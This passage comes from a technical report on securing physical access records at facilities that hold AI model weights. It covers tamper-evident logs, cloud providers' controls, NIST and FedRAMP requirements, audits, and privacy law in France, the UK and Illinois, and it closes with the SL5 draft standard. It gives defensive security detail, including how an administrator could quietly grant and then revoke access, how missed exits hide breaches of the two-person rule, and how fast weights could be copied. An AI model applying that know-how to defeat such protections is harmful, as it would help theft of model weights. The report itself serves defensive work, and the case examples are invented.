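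An event that someone drops before sealing leaves no proof, so on an Axis controller the seal would have to come before the filter that keeps some events out of the log. Even then, an intruder who controls the device could open the door without creating an event. Detecting this requires a second record from equipment the intruder doesn't control, such as a door sensor wired to a different controller with its own sealed log. If the sensor recorded the door opening at 02:14 and the door's own controller recorded nothing, an investigator would know to examine the door's controller first.

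## Cloud data centres: protecting, reviewing and auditing access records

A tamper-evident access log is of little use unless someone reviews it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent data centre capacity to AI developers, publish more about how they manage and review physical access than most AI developers do. They describe their procedures, but outsiders cannot see how closely staff follow them.

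### Getting access and losing it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, grants access to a named part of a building for a limited time. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, employees must give a business reason and name the layer of the data centre they need to reach. An outside contractor needs an AWS employee to apply on their behalf. Access ends when the approved period expires, even if the person still works for Amazon.

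Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, part of its contract with cloud customers, requires the requester's manager and the data centre director to approve requests for an electronic card. In answers to a standard security questionnaire, Google (2023) says it keeps records of employees' physical access "according to Google's retention policy", but does not give the retention period. Microsoft tracks access requests in a ticketing system and renews access only if the business need remains.

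| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on access | Set in each request | Not stated | Set in each request |
| Removal | Automatic when the HR record ends or the approved time runs out | Not stated | Immediate when someone leaves or transfers |
| Review of access rights | "Regularly" | Not stated | Every quarter |
| Retention of door logs | Not stated | Set by an unpublished policy | Not stated |
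| Retention of video | As law and compliance rules require | Up to 30 days | At least 90 days, unless local law differs |

With quarterly reviews, people who no longer need access can keep it for half a quarter on average, or about six and a half weeks, unless it expires or somebody removes it first. Expiry dates help only if approvals are short, and neither AWS nor Microsoft says how long an approval usually lasts.

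Google keeps video for at most 30 days, so some footage may disappear sooner. If the same limit had applied in Linwei Ding's case, Google's investigators would have had less than a week left to save the earliest clip of someone scanning his badge.

Microsoft gives the most detail about visitors. Visitors must stay with an escort, and their badges don't open any doors. A badge that a visitor takes home expires within 24 hours. Security staff count temporary badges at the start and end of every shift and audit physical keys daily, so they should notice a missing badge or key within a day.

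All three companies describe stronger door controls than an ordinary office has. AWS requires people to badge in and out of server rooms, and an alarm sounds if someone enters without authenticating or leaves without badging. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time after checking their badge and scanning their eyes. Microsoft has cameras on the front and back of every server rack.

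Google also compares physical alarms with signals from its machines. In one example it gives, a rack door alarm is followed by a signal that someone has opened a machine's case. Google's systems can then wipe sensitive data from the affected workloads and isolate the rack from the network. This could protect model weights before a guard arrives, though a false alarm might interrupt a training run.

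None of these documents gives an interval for reading the door log itself. Google investigates failed entry attempts "as appropriate", and AWS compares physical and network records "on an as-needed basis", so each company decides when to do this. AWS does not allow customers to tour its data centres, so they cannot easily check for themselves. Google's contract gives customers covered by European data protection law a right to audits, including inspections.

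### NIST's controls and FedRAMP's intervals

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security requirements for US federal systems. It often leaves a blank for how often a task must be done, which each organisation fills in. FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to fill in most of these blanks.

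Four of the controls deal directly with people entering a building. The FedRAMP values below come from summaries by compliance services: The Art of Service's *FedRAMP High PE-2*, myctrl.tools' *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access* and Cloudaware's *PE-8 Visitor Access Records (L)(M)(H)*.

| Control | What the organisation must do | FedRAMP's earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| PE-2 | Approve and maintain a list of people with access, and review it | Review at least quarterly, for the most sensitive systems |
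| PE-3 | Check authorisation at entry points, keep door logs, escort visitors and secure keys | No retention period for the door log |
| PE-6 | Monitor physical access, and review door logs at intervals and after signs of an incident | Review at least monthly |
| PE-8 | Keep and review visitor records, and report anomalies | Keep for at least one year and review at least monthly |

PE-2 requires a review of who still needs access, which Microsoft carries out every quarter. PE-6 requires a review of what people did with their access. This second review could show that someone on the access list had started visiting the data hall at two in the morning, which the quarterly check would not reveal.

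Three more controls deal with computer records in general. AU-6 requires an organisation to review its audit records for unusual activity, and to review them more or less closely as the risk changes. AU-8 requires time stamps to use UTC or make the difference from UTC clear. AU-9 requires the organisation to protect the records from being read, altered or deleted without authorisation. A door system is a computer system, and the PACS Modernization Working Group's *Security Control Overlay of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (2020) applies the catalogue to such systems. A federal door log therefore needs the protections for computer records as well as the reviews in the table.

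FedRAMP is abandoning most of its fixed values. It announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that cloud companies would set their own values and list them in their security documents. Companies that already hold this type of certification must switch at their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, which lists the values that remain, has none for the four physical controls above.

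FedRAMP argues that companies tend to treat a minimum requirement as a maximum. If a rule requires a task every 30 days, they aim for that, even when their commercial service does it daily. This argument is persuasive for automated scans, which take little effort to repeat. Reviewing a door log takes staff time, so a company free to choose may well choose an interval longer than a month. Federal agencies will be able to see the interval it chose, but other customers may have to ask.

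### Keeping records out of an administrator's reach

AU-9 calls for access records to be protected but does not prescribe a particular design. A site can combine four ordinary measures, which also work on door systems too old to support the cryptographic seals described in the previous section.

The most urgent measure is to copy each event to a separate system as soon as it arrives. If the door server sends its log each midnight, an administrator has almost 22 hours to alter the record of T. Brandt's 02:14 entry before it is copied. If the server sends each event within a second, the administrator would have to act before Brandt entered, for example by stopping the copying. The separate system should therefore raise an alarm when events stop arriving. It should also compare the two copies every day, because a difference is a strong sign of tampering or a fault.

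The copy should go into write-once storage, where files can be added but not changed or deleted until a set date. Some products let a senior administrator lift the lock early, which removes much of the protection. Stricter products let nobody lift it early, so the company has to choose the retention period carefully, and privacy law may limit its choice. Unlike a seal, write-once storage preserves the original record, unless someone destroys the disks.

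The people who manage the door access system should not also manage the stored logs. FedRAMP's *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5* advises, under separation of duties, that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. A small AI company may have only one person who can do these jobs. It could pay an outside firm to hold a copy of the logs, as long as its own administrator cannot order the firm to delete anything.

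Microsoft applies a similar split to its cloud services. Its *Identity and access management overview* explains that data centre staff have no logical access to its online services systems, which other teams manage remotely, so someone who can touch a server should not be able to log in to it. Microsoft does not say whether the same split protects its door logs.

Finally, the site has to log changes to access rights and alarm settings. Suppose an administrator gives a friend access to the data hall at 01:50, the friend enters at 02:05, and the administrator removes the access at 02:40. The door log shows an ordinary granted entry, and reviewers find nothing wrong at the next quarterly review because the friend is no longer on the list. Only the log of changes shows that the administrator added the friend and then removed them.

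A simple rule could flag every access right that lasted less than a day, and every alarm that someone switched off and on again within an hour. Most of these cases would have innocent explanations, such as a delivery or a repair. The reports should go to someone outside the team that manages the doors.

### A monthly review of one data hall

In this invented example, a reviewer checks an AI data hall's March 2026 access records on 8 April. The reviewer has read-only access to the door system. People entered the hall 3,140 times that month, far too many entries to check by hand, so software compares the log with other records and lists the mismatches.

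| Comparison | Checked | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| People with access against current staff and contractor lists | 58 people | 3 |
| Leavers against later use of their badges | 4 leavers | 1 |
| Entries outside shift hours against work orders | 23 entries | 1 |
| Visitor records against their escorts' entries | 14 visits | 1 |
| Alarms against closing reports | 9 alarms | 0 |
| Changes to rights and alarm settings against approvals | 17 changes | 0 |

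Several of these comparisons depend on records that the security team does not keep. Microsoft, for example, tracks data centre maintenance and work orders in a dedicated computer system. If work orders existed only in emails, the reviewer would have to investigate all 23 entries by hand.

Most of the mismatches are easy to resolve. Two of the three people with unexplained access have moved to other teams and never used their access, so an administrator removes it. The shift lead confirms that the entry without a work order came from a technician who had swapped shifts. A visitor with no recorded departure time had signed out at the gate.

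The third person with unexplained access is R. Osei, the leaver whose badge someone used. Osei's contract ended on 12 March, but the badge opened the hall at 10:42 on 19 March. No alarm sounded because the badge was still valid in the door system and the entry was during working hours. The leaving date might be wrong, Osei might have come back, or somebody else might have used the badge.

The reviewer takes these steps:

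1. Osei's employer confirms the leaving date and says that Osei handed in the badge that day.
2. The video from 19 March shows someone who does not resemble Osei's photograph.
3. The badge desk's inventory shows that it issued the same card to a new contractor, L. Haas, on 16 March.
4. The record of changes shows that nobody updated the card's holder or its access rights.
5. Haas had approval to enter the hall from 16 March and matches the person in the video.

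The badge desk had given Haas Osei's returned card without clearing it. Haas was allowed in the hall, but every entry appeared under Osei's name. The card also gave access to a locked cage that Haas was not approved to enter. The reviewer searches the log and finds that the card never opened the cage.

An administrator cancels the card and gives Haas a new one. The reviewer adds a correction for each use of the old card since 16 March and leaves the original events unchanged. The reviewer also checks whether the desk has reissued any other returned cards without clearing them. Microsoft requires its staff to remove a visitor badge's access levels before anyone reuses it, which would have prevented the error.

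A monthly review is slow for this kind of problem. Comparing leavers with the access list takes a computer a few seconds, so the site could do it every night. A nightly check would have flagged Osei's access on 12 March, four days before Haas received the card. Contractors need particular attention because the company's own HR system may never record their departure. Another NIST control, PS-7, requires outside firms to report when staff with badges leave or transfer.

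Video retention also has to fit the review schedule. The footage from 19 March was 20 days old when the reviewer asked for it. With a 30-day limit, footage from the first eight days of March would already be gone. A site that reviews its log monthly should probably keep video for at least 60 days, to allow time for the review and any investigation that follows.

### What a SOC 2 auditor samples

Most customers rely on an auditor to check that reviews like this take place. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls for security and related subjects. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the firm also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Google issues Type II reports for its core cloud services every quarter.

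The auditor tests the controls that the company has described. Microsoft's list of audited data centre controls includes access provisioning and user access reviews. To test provisioning, an auditor might pick 25 people who received access during the audit period and check that each has an approval dated before their badge started working. To test the quarterly reviews, the auditor might ask for evidence from two quarters and check that staff removed the access they had marked for removal. AWS says that auditors may also watch entrances, examine camera footage and test door devices, depending on the type of audit.

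Sampling can easily miss a rare failure. If the data hall loses 48 people a year and the auditor checks ten of them, the chance that Osei is among the ten is 10/48, or about 21%. If 2% of approvals are missing, a sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Auditors use such samples to judge whether a control generally works, and they are reasonable for that purpose, but a single missed failure can be enough to let an intruder in.

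The list the auditor samples from also matters. A list from the ticketing system contains only people who requested access, so it would omit a friend whom an administrator added directly to the door system. The auditor would at least have a chance of finding the friend by sampling from the door system's own record of changes and then looking for matching tickets.

An auditor's clean opinion means that the tested controls met the criteria in all important respects during the period. The auditor does not look for past break-ins, and one could have happened even if every control worked. The false scans of Ding's badge would have passed a test of badge approvals, because his access was approved. A person who tailgates into a hall leaves no record for the auditor to sample.

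The company also decides what the report covers. In Google's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report* (2019), a shorter, public version of a SOC 2 report, management takes responsibility for identifying the system and describing its boundaries. An AI developer could rent space in a well-audited data centre while no report covers its own offices, where researchers discuss unpublished methods. Customers who receive the full SOC 2 report should read the system description and the list of exceptions, because an auditor can find individual failures and still give a favourable opinion.

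### The Facebook outage and emergency entry

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran infrastructure at Facebook (now Meta), explained the cause the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting Facebook's data centres. It disconnected them instead, and a bug stopped an auditing tool from blocking the command. The servers that direct internet traffic to Facebook then withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres. The outage also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to fix it.

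Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. Janardhan wrote that this took time because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even from inside, so staff had to activate special access procedures. The New York Times reported that some employees could not enter offices and conference rooms because their badges had stopped working.

These may have been separate problems. Janardhan does not mention badges, and the company has not explained why they failed. Since many door controllers keep working without a network, the affected doors may have depended on a central server.

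Janardhan considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That tradeoff is probably also worth making for a building that holds model weights. But a site can reduce the delay by preparing for emergency entry, without weakening its normal controls.

Guards need a recent printed list of the people they may admit, with photographs, in case they can't look anyone up. They also need a way to reach a manager without using the company's network. A mechanical key can open the door if the electronic lock fails, and it should stay in a sealed container so that any use is obvious. People should enter the most sensitive rooms in pairs.

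For each entry, the guard should write down:

- the person's name and the identity document they showed
- the door, and the times of entry and exit
- the reason for the visit
- who approved it, and how the guard confirmed the approval
- the number of any key or temporary badge the person received

The sheets should be numbered so that a missing one is noticeable. The guard should also check the clock or watch used for the times against a reliable source and record the difference.

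When the system recovers, staff add the handwritten entries to the log as new records, marked as manual so that no one mistakes them for badge-reader records. Each record gives the time written on the sheet, the time it was typed and the name of the person who typed it. Staff should also save a scan of each sheet in the write-once store.

Someone other than the guard then compares the records. Suppose the sheets show seven people entering a data hall and leaving again, each alone, so the door should have opened 14 times. The door sensor recorded 15 openings, the extra one at 12:20. If video shows the guard looking in to check on an engineer, the reviewer notes this and closes the question. If there is no video, the reviewer should treat the opening as a possible intrusion and have someone inspect the racks. Staff also have to collect the keys, cancel the temporary badges and check that every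 door has locked again.

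## European and Illinois law: limits on badge and biometric records

An employer in Europe can break the law by keeping door records too long, or by using them for a purpose it never told staff about. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and the UK has kept its own version. A door log qualifies even if it contains only badge numbers, because the employer has the list of badge holders. A 2008 Illinois law covers only biometric data such as fingerprints, but it lets workers sue for fixed sums.

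### Three months in France

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has long advised employers to delete badge records after three months. Its current list of retention periods for staff data, *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), keeps that figure.

| Record | How long to keep it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entries made without a biometric check | 3 months | Recommended |
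| Entries made with a biometric check | 6 months | Binding |
| Biometric template (the data a reader compares with a finger or face) | Until the person loses access | Binding |
| Security video | 1 month | Binding |
| Records of staff activity used to detect intrusions and audit security | 6 months to 1 year | Recommended |

A company could try to justify keeping a year of badge records for a data hall, since the three-month period is only advice. The six-month limit for biometric doors is stricter, but an employer may archive entries for longer if the law requires it or if the employer wants evidence for a possible lawsuit.

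A security team would find it hard to justify applying the last row, which allows up to a year, to door records. The period runs from the moment of "connection", which suggests computer logins.

France's one-month limit on keeping video is a bigger practical problem. A site that reviews its door log monthly needs about 60 days of footage, so a French site would have to review the log every week or two instead. If the employer starts disciplinary or criminal proceedings, it can extract the relevant footage and keep it until the proceedings end.

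In a leaflet on workplace access, the CNIL (2018) says employers may control entry to buildings and restricted rooms but may not monitor movement inside the premises. A reader on a data hall door seems acceptable under this rule. Readers along every corridor would be harder to defend, and software that learns each person's usual route between rooms, like the system Cheh tested at a railway station, comes close to what the CNIL forbids. Employers must also inform or consult staff representatives before installing a system, and may not use it to track the hours those representatives spend on their duties.

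### A fingerprint reader at a French door

French employers that want biometric doors must follow binding rules that the CNIL adopted in 2019. They must document why they need biometrics, and Netter (2019) stresses in *Règlement biométrie au travail* that convenience is not enough. Proskauer's *French DPA Issues Robust Model Regulation for Biometric Access Controls* (2019) lists circumstances that can justify biometrics, including dangerous machinery, valuables and confidential materials. Model weights fit the last category well, but the employer must still show why badges or passwords would not be secure enough.

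The rules also cover where the template is stored. It can be on a badge the employee carries, in a central database that only the employee's secret can unlock, or in a database the employer can read without the employee's help. The employer must choose the least intrusive arrangement that works. Netter thinks a badge would do in the overwhelming majority of cases. The CNIL's examples of exceptions include clean rooms for making microchips, where carrying a badge could cause contamination, a problem that data halls don't have.

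In the most private version, the card compares the fingerprint itself and sends the door only a yes or no. The log then contains the result of the check, which is normally all an investigator needs. Because the door relies on the card's answer, the card should also sign a challenge, as PIV cards do.

### Serco Leisure

In February 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record attendance. According to the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024), the scans affected 2,283 people at 38 sites. All the sites scanned faces, and two also scanned fingerprints. The investigation began after an ICO employee noticed a face scanner at one of the sites.

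Serco said that a minority of staff had abused paper sign-in sheets, and that employees at one site shared their cards and left them in communal areas. It wanted to prevent "buddy punching", or clocking in for an absent colleague. Linwei Ding's intern at Google similarly made him appear present when he was absent.

The ICO accepted that Serco needed to record when people worked, but not that it needed facial recognition to do so. Serco had no figures on how many people cheated and could not show why disciplining them would be inadequate. Cards, fobs and sign-in sheets were less intrusive alternatives. The ICO said that a necessary measure must be a targeted and proportionate way to achieve its purpose, not just a useful one.

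It also found that staff had no real choice. Serco warned in its written procedure that refusing to enrol could lead to disciplinary action. When one employee complained, the company offered a meeting with the software supplier instead of another way to clock in.

The order gave Serco three months to stop the scans and destroy any data it had no legal duty to keep. The company told National Technology News (*ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*) that staff had received the system well and that outside lawyers had approved it. Serco had 28 days to appeal but said it would abide by the decision, Biometric Update reported. It seems not to have appealed.

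### Why a data hall might pass the test

A company guarding model weights could meet several of the points on which Serco failed. When a leisure centre employee clocks in for a friend, the employer overpays some wages and can discipline them both. If someone with a borrowed card copies model weights, disciplining the card's owner does not recover the files. The company would also scan fewer people; 58 had access to the invented data hall in the monthly review.

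It would still need evidence that cards and PINs are inadequate. The law firm DLA Piper concludes that even biometric attendance checks might be lawful in an exceptional case, if the employer could prove widespread abuse and that other methods had failed. The Google case is only weak evidence, because the intern scanned the badge at an office entrance. A record of shared cards or tailgating at the data hall would be much more persuasive.

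The argument is weaker for an office's front door, where the company would scan everyone to protect much less. It is weaker still if the company also uses the scans to check working hours, a use the CNIL considers disproportionate.

Some people may refuse biometric checks, even at a data hall. The ICO's *Can we use biometric data for time and attendance control and monitoring* advises employers to offer an alternative, such as a card or PIN, and warns that biometric access without one is likely to be very hard to justify. But an insider who planned to lend out a card would choose the card. A better alternative would be for a guard to compare the person's face with a photograph, which would be slower but should be manageable for a room that 58 people can enter.

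A company could instead argue that it doesn't need consent. The ICO's consultation draft *Data protection requirements when using biometric data*, since replaced by final guidance, describes a legal condition for using such data to prevent or detect crime. It applies when asking for consent would defeat the purpose, and the employer must show a substantial public interest. Protecting trade secrets might not qualify, but keeping a dangerous model away from criminals or a hostile government is more likely to.

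### Illinois: permission and damages

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) has no necessity test. A private company can put a fingerprint reader on any door, including the one to the canteen, provided that it follows the Act's procedure:

- It must publish a written policy with a retention schedule.
- Before the first scan, it must tell each person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long.
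- It must get a written release from each person, which since August 2024 can be an electronic signature.
- It must destroy the data once the original purpose has ended, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

The purpose of holding biometric data for a door system normally ends when the employee leaves, so a company should not treat three years as its standard retention period. An Illinois employer can make signing the release a condition of employment, but in the UK the ICO would be unlikely to regard such consent as freely given.

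The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. It does not cover badge numbers or photographs, so it does not limit an ordinary access log. It is less clear whether the Act covers a log entry recording that a named person's fingerprint matched, because it also covers information based on a biometric identifier if a company uses that information to identify someone.

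Anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue for at least $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees. The original Act set these sums "for each violation", so workers could argue that every scan counted separately. Since the 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same identifier by the same method count as one violation, with at most one recovery per person.

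Under the original Act, if the data hall from the monthly review had used fingerprints without getting releases, its 3,140 entries in March could have supported a claim for $3.14 million at the lower rate. Under the amended Act, all 58 people together could claim $58,000 at that rate, however long the scans continued. A site that took both fingerprints and iris scans could still owe each person twice. The amendment has no provision on whether the limit applies to scans made before it took effect on 2 August 2024.

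### The dispute over long records

Security teams want to keep door logs for a long time because companies often discover insider theft late. Google learned about Ding's presentation in Beijing almost eight months after he had finished copying its documents. If he had instead carried a drive out of the building in May, a door log whose records were deleted after three months would have shown nothing of that visit by December.

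Workers object that a long log records far more than theft. A year of entries can show who arrives late, takes long breaks or attends union meetings. Staff cannot easily refuse to use the door, and they have to trust managers not to search the log later for other reasons.

Geneva has its own data protection law. According to Cour de justice de Genève's *A/1536/2024* (2024), a public employer there used the log of a key that opened secure doors in its HR department to check an employee's working hours. The data protection commissioner objected that the log was meant to detect improper entry, and that a supervisor could have monitored the employee's hours directly. The employer maintained that its use of the log was lawful.

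There is also a security argument for the commissioner's view. The badge lending at Google suggests that staff have a reason to falsify records used to check their attendance or set their pay. A company that wants a reliable security log should probably measure attendance some other way. An employer can't reasonably be expected to ignore serious fraud it finds while investigating a theft, but it can tell staff in advance when it will use the log for discipline.

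Retention periods can also differ by door. A company has a much better case for keeping a year of records from the room that holds the model weights than from the lift lobby, and the log for that room contains little information about when employees take breaks.

### Deleting an entry from a sealed log

An operator can meet a deletion deadline and keep its log tamper-evident by erasing the readable entry and keeping its hash. If the operator removed the whole entry, the log would show that it was missing.

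Suppose T. Brandt's entry is event 5 in the tree of eight events described earlier, and the operator hashed it with a random salt. When the entry expires, the operator erases the event and the salt but keeps *h₅*. The hashes above it don't change, so *R₈* still matches the signed tree head. Anyone who needs to prove event 4, which requires *h₅*, can still do so. An auditor can see that event 5 existed, but not whose it was.

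Investigators who need Brandt's entry can save it before the deadline, together with its salt, the signed tree head and the three hashes in its proof. They can then prove years later that nobody has altered it, even if the operator has erased every other entry from that week. An operator can therefore delete most of its log on time without weakening the evidence in an open case.

The operator has to erase the entry from backups and auditors' copies as well. Write-once storage prevents early deletion, so its lock should end when the retention period does. Alternatively, the site can store only encrypted entries there and destroy the key to erase them.

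In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a starting secret, *A₀*, generates every entry's key, so erasing one key achieves nothing while *A₀* still exists. A site could start a new sealed log with a new *A₀* each month, and destroy each log's secret when its first entry expires. With a three-month limit, entries from the end of a month would last only about two months. Starting a new log every day would reduce the lost retention time to a day.

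### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

European regulators have not clearly settled whether the hash left after a record is deleted still counts as personal data. If it does, the company has not fully deleted the record. The closest guidance concerns blockchains, which are shared databases that also link their entries with hashes. Guidelines from the board of EU data protection regulators (EDPB, 2026) require companies to respect storage limits and erasure rights, even though blockchains have no standard way to delete a transaction.

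During the consultation on the EDPB's draft blockchain guidelines, Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked whether a hash becomes anonymous once the secret used to make it, such as a salt, is gone. It thought this solution was implicit in the draft. The final version, adopted in July 2026, made very few changes, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. An operator that still has the salt can link the hash to the entry, so the hash is hard to call anonymous. It is much less clear whether the hash is anonymous after the operator has destroyed the salt.

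A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice helps the company's case. The court took a relative view of what counts as personal data (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*), and the European Data Protection Board followed it in draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. The same data can therefore be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, 2026, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*). A witness that holds only tree heads has no realistic way to identify Brandt. Neither does the operator if it has destroyed every copy of the entry and the salt, but it can still make the link if a forgotten backup survives.

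Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* notes that a proposed EU reform, which the EDPB opposes, would write parts of the ruling into the definition of personal data.

When events 4 to 7 have all expired, a cautious company can go further and discard their four separate hashes, keeping only *h₄₅₆₇*, from which *R₈* can still be calculated. Doing this for a whole day leaves one hash for everyone who used the doors, and no separate value for Brandt's entry. However, an auditor whose last tree head dates from the middle of that day can then no longer check that the log has only grown since, so the company should wait until every auditor has checked a tree head from the end of that day or later.

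## The SL5 draft standard: access records for frontier AI facilities

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard specifically for buildings where companies train AI models, unlike the standards and laws described so far. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, has strict rules about who may enter a room with access to model weights, but very few about the records of those entries.

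### Five security levels

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that RAND, a US research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defined each level by the attackers a company should be able to stop, then drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate the minimum measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for entry and its records |
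|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud data centres with guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Entry for authorised people only, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines, and frequent sweeps for intruders and devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A paper and a digital record of every entry, without exceptions |
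| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards, and nobody alone with the system |

Each level includes the measures below it. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks, not as a standard that a company can comply with.

Protection against insiders begins at SL3, so a company could adopt every SL2 measure and still be vulnerable to cases like those at Google and OpenAI.

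At SL4, RAND also wants hardware to prevent anyone from editing the logs of people and programs using the weights. One option is a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction and can send the records to a separate network. RAND does not extend this measure to door logs, though the same hardware would work for them.

The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

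### Inside a Red Zone

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the draft so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. This attacker has a state's support, can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and may recruit insiders or break into buildings as well as hack. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself.

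Every machine on the protected network, and every place where someone can use that network, must be inside a Red Zone. This applies to offices as well as data centres. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling are unbroken, and it has soundproofing, shielding against radio emissions, and normally no windows.

The construction rules come from "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold some of its most sensitive material. Which rules apply depends on whether a company is mainly concerned about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas. Thiergart and colleagues do not list the rules in each subset, so two companies could both follow the draft and build quite different rooms.

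The draft has three main rules for entry:

- Every entrance and exit needs a vestibule with interlocking doors. At entrances, this must include multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect tailgating.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times. "Authorised" means cleared to SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels for staff.
- Anyone else, including suppliers and staff at SenL-4, needs a continuous escort who holds SenL-5, and the company must log all their activities.

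Thiergart and colleagues expect the vestibules to prevent credential sharing, but that depends on which authentication factors are used. A card and a PIN count as multi-factor authentication, but their owner can lend both, and the draft does not specifically require biometrics.

The duty to log an escorted visitor's activities is also open to interpretation. A door system can record when a supplier's technician arrived and left, but not which cable the technician touched. Unless the racks have their own readers, the escort will have to write that down. The record then depends on the escort's honesty, which is a weakness if the escort is a malicious insider.

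Another rule bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones. It seems aimed at video conferencing, but read literally it would also ban security cameras. An operator could then watch people enter the vestibule but not see which row of racks they walked to. Contactless badge readers work by radio, so a site might also have to put its exit readers in the vestibule or use cards that plug into the reader.

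### Five minutes or fifteen

Thiergart and colleagues adopt two alarm response times from ICD 705. The limit is five minutes for open storage, where secret material is accessible outside a locked container, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where the material is in government-approved containers while the room is empty. Both limits apply to the response, whereas the 15-minute limit in the electricity grid standard applies only to sending the alert.

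The draft does not classify data halls as open or closed storage, but a hall that holds model weights looks much more like open storage, because a server in use cannot be kept in a locked safe. In the earlier example of M. Keller's unscheduled repair, the guard reached the hall just under ten minutes after the alert, which would meet the longer limit but not the shorter one.

At one gigabyte a second, an intruder could copy 300 gigabytes in five minutes and 900 in 15. RAND advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size, partly because a model can remain capable when its weights are stored less precisely. A one-terabyte model's useful size would then be at most 100 gigabytes, which an intruder could copy in 100 seconds, so even a five-minute response would be too slow alone. RAND's SL4 measures include removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy,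 which would make it harder to plug in a drive.

### Counting the people in a room

The draft does not explain how to check that two authorised people are present. A door system can do it by counting. Let *a* be the number of SenL-5 holders in the room and *v* the number of other people. For each group, the number inside at time *t* is

number inside at the start + entries since then − exits since then

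added up over every door to the room. The two-person rule is broken whenever

*a* + *v* > 0 and *a* < 2

A SenL-5 holder who alone escorts a technician breaks the rule, even though two people are in the room, so a repair by an outside supplier takes two SenL-5 holders away from other work.

The formula allows a Red Zone to be empty, even though "at all times" could mean that two people must be there day and night. The response time for closed storage implies that Red Zones are sometimes unoccupied.

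A vestibule that admits one person at a time complicates the count, because the first person to enter is alone in the room until the second comes through, and the second to leave is alone once the first has gone. The system must either allow a short gap, perhaps a minute, or let two people through together, with the tailgating sensor set to accept exactly two.

A more serious problem is a missed exit. In this invented example, T. Brandt, M. Keller and L. Haas all hold SenL-5.

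| Time | What happens | Inside, according to the log | Actually inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00:00 | Brandt enters | 1 | 1 |
| 22:00:30 | Keller enters | 2 | 2 |
| 23:10 | Haas enters | 3 | 3 |
| 23:40 | Haas leaves, but the system records no exit | 3 | 2 |
| 00:15 | Keller leaves | 2 | 1 |
| 01:05 | Brandt leaves | 1 | 0 |

Brandt is alone for 50 minutes, but no alarm sounds because the log still shows two people. It sounds only after 01:05, when the log shows one person in a room that is now empty. An operator who checks the room will probably blame the equipment and reset the count. Only someone who retraces the evening's events would discover that Brandt had been alone.

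The log's count of people inside equals the true count plus missed exits minus missed entries. A missed entry tends to cause a false alarm, which gets attention, but a missed exit can hide a real violation, so exit records matter at least as much as entry records. The draft requires vestibules at exits but specifies authentication only for entry points. Without a badge check on the way out, there may be no exit event to count.

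These errors also accumulate. If people leave a hall 60 times a day and the system misses one exit in 1,000, it will miss one about every 17 days. After a year without corrections or missed entries, the log would list about 22 people as present who had already left, and the two-person alarm would be effectively useless.

Anti-passback would reveal the error when Haas next tried to enter, but that could be days later. The vestibule's tailgating sensors could reveal it sooner if they counted people in both directions and the system compared that count with the badge count. The motion sensors that ICD 705 requires can indicate that a room is empty, but they are unlikely to distinguish one person from two. At a hall that is never empty, staff should also count the people inside at every shift change and record any correction as a new entry.

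### What version 0.1 leaves for later

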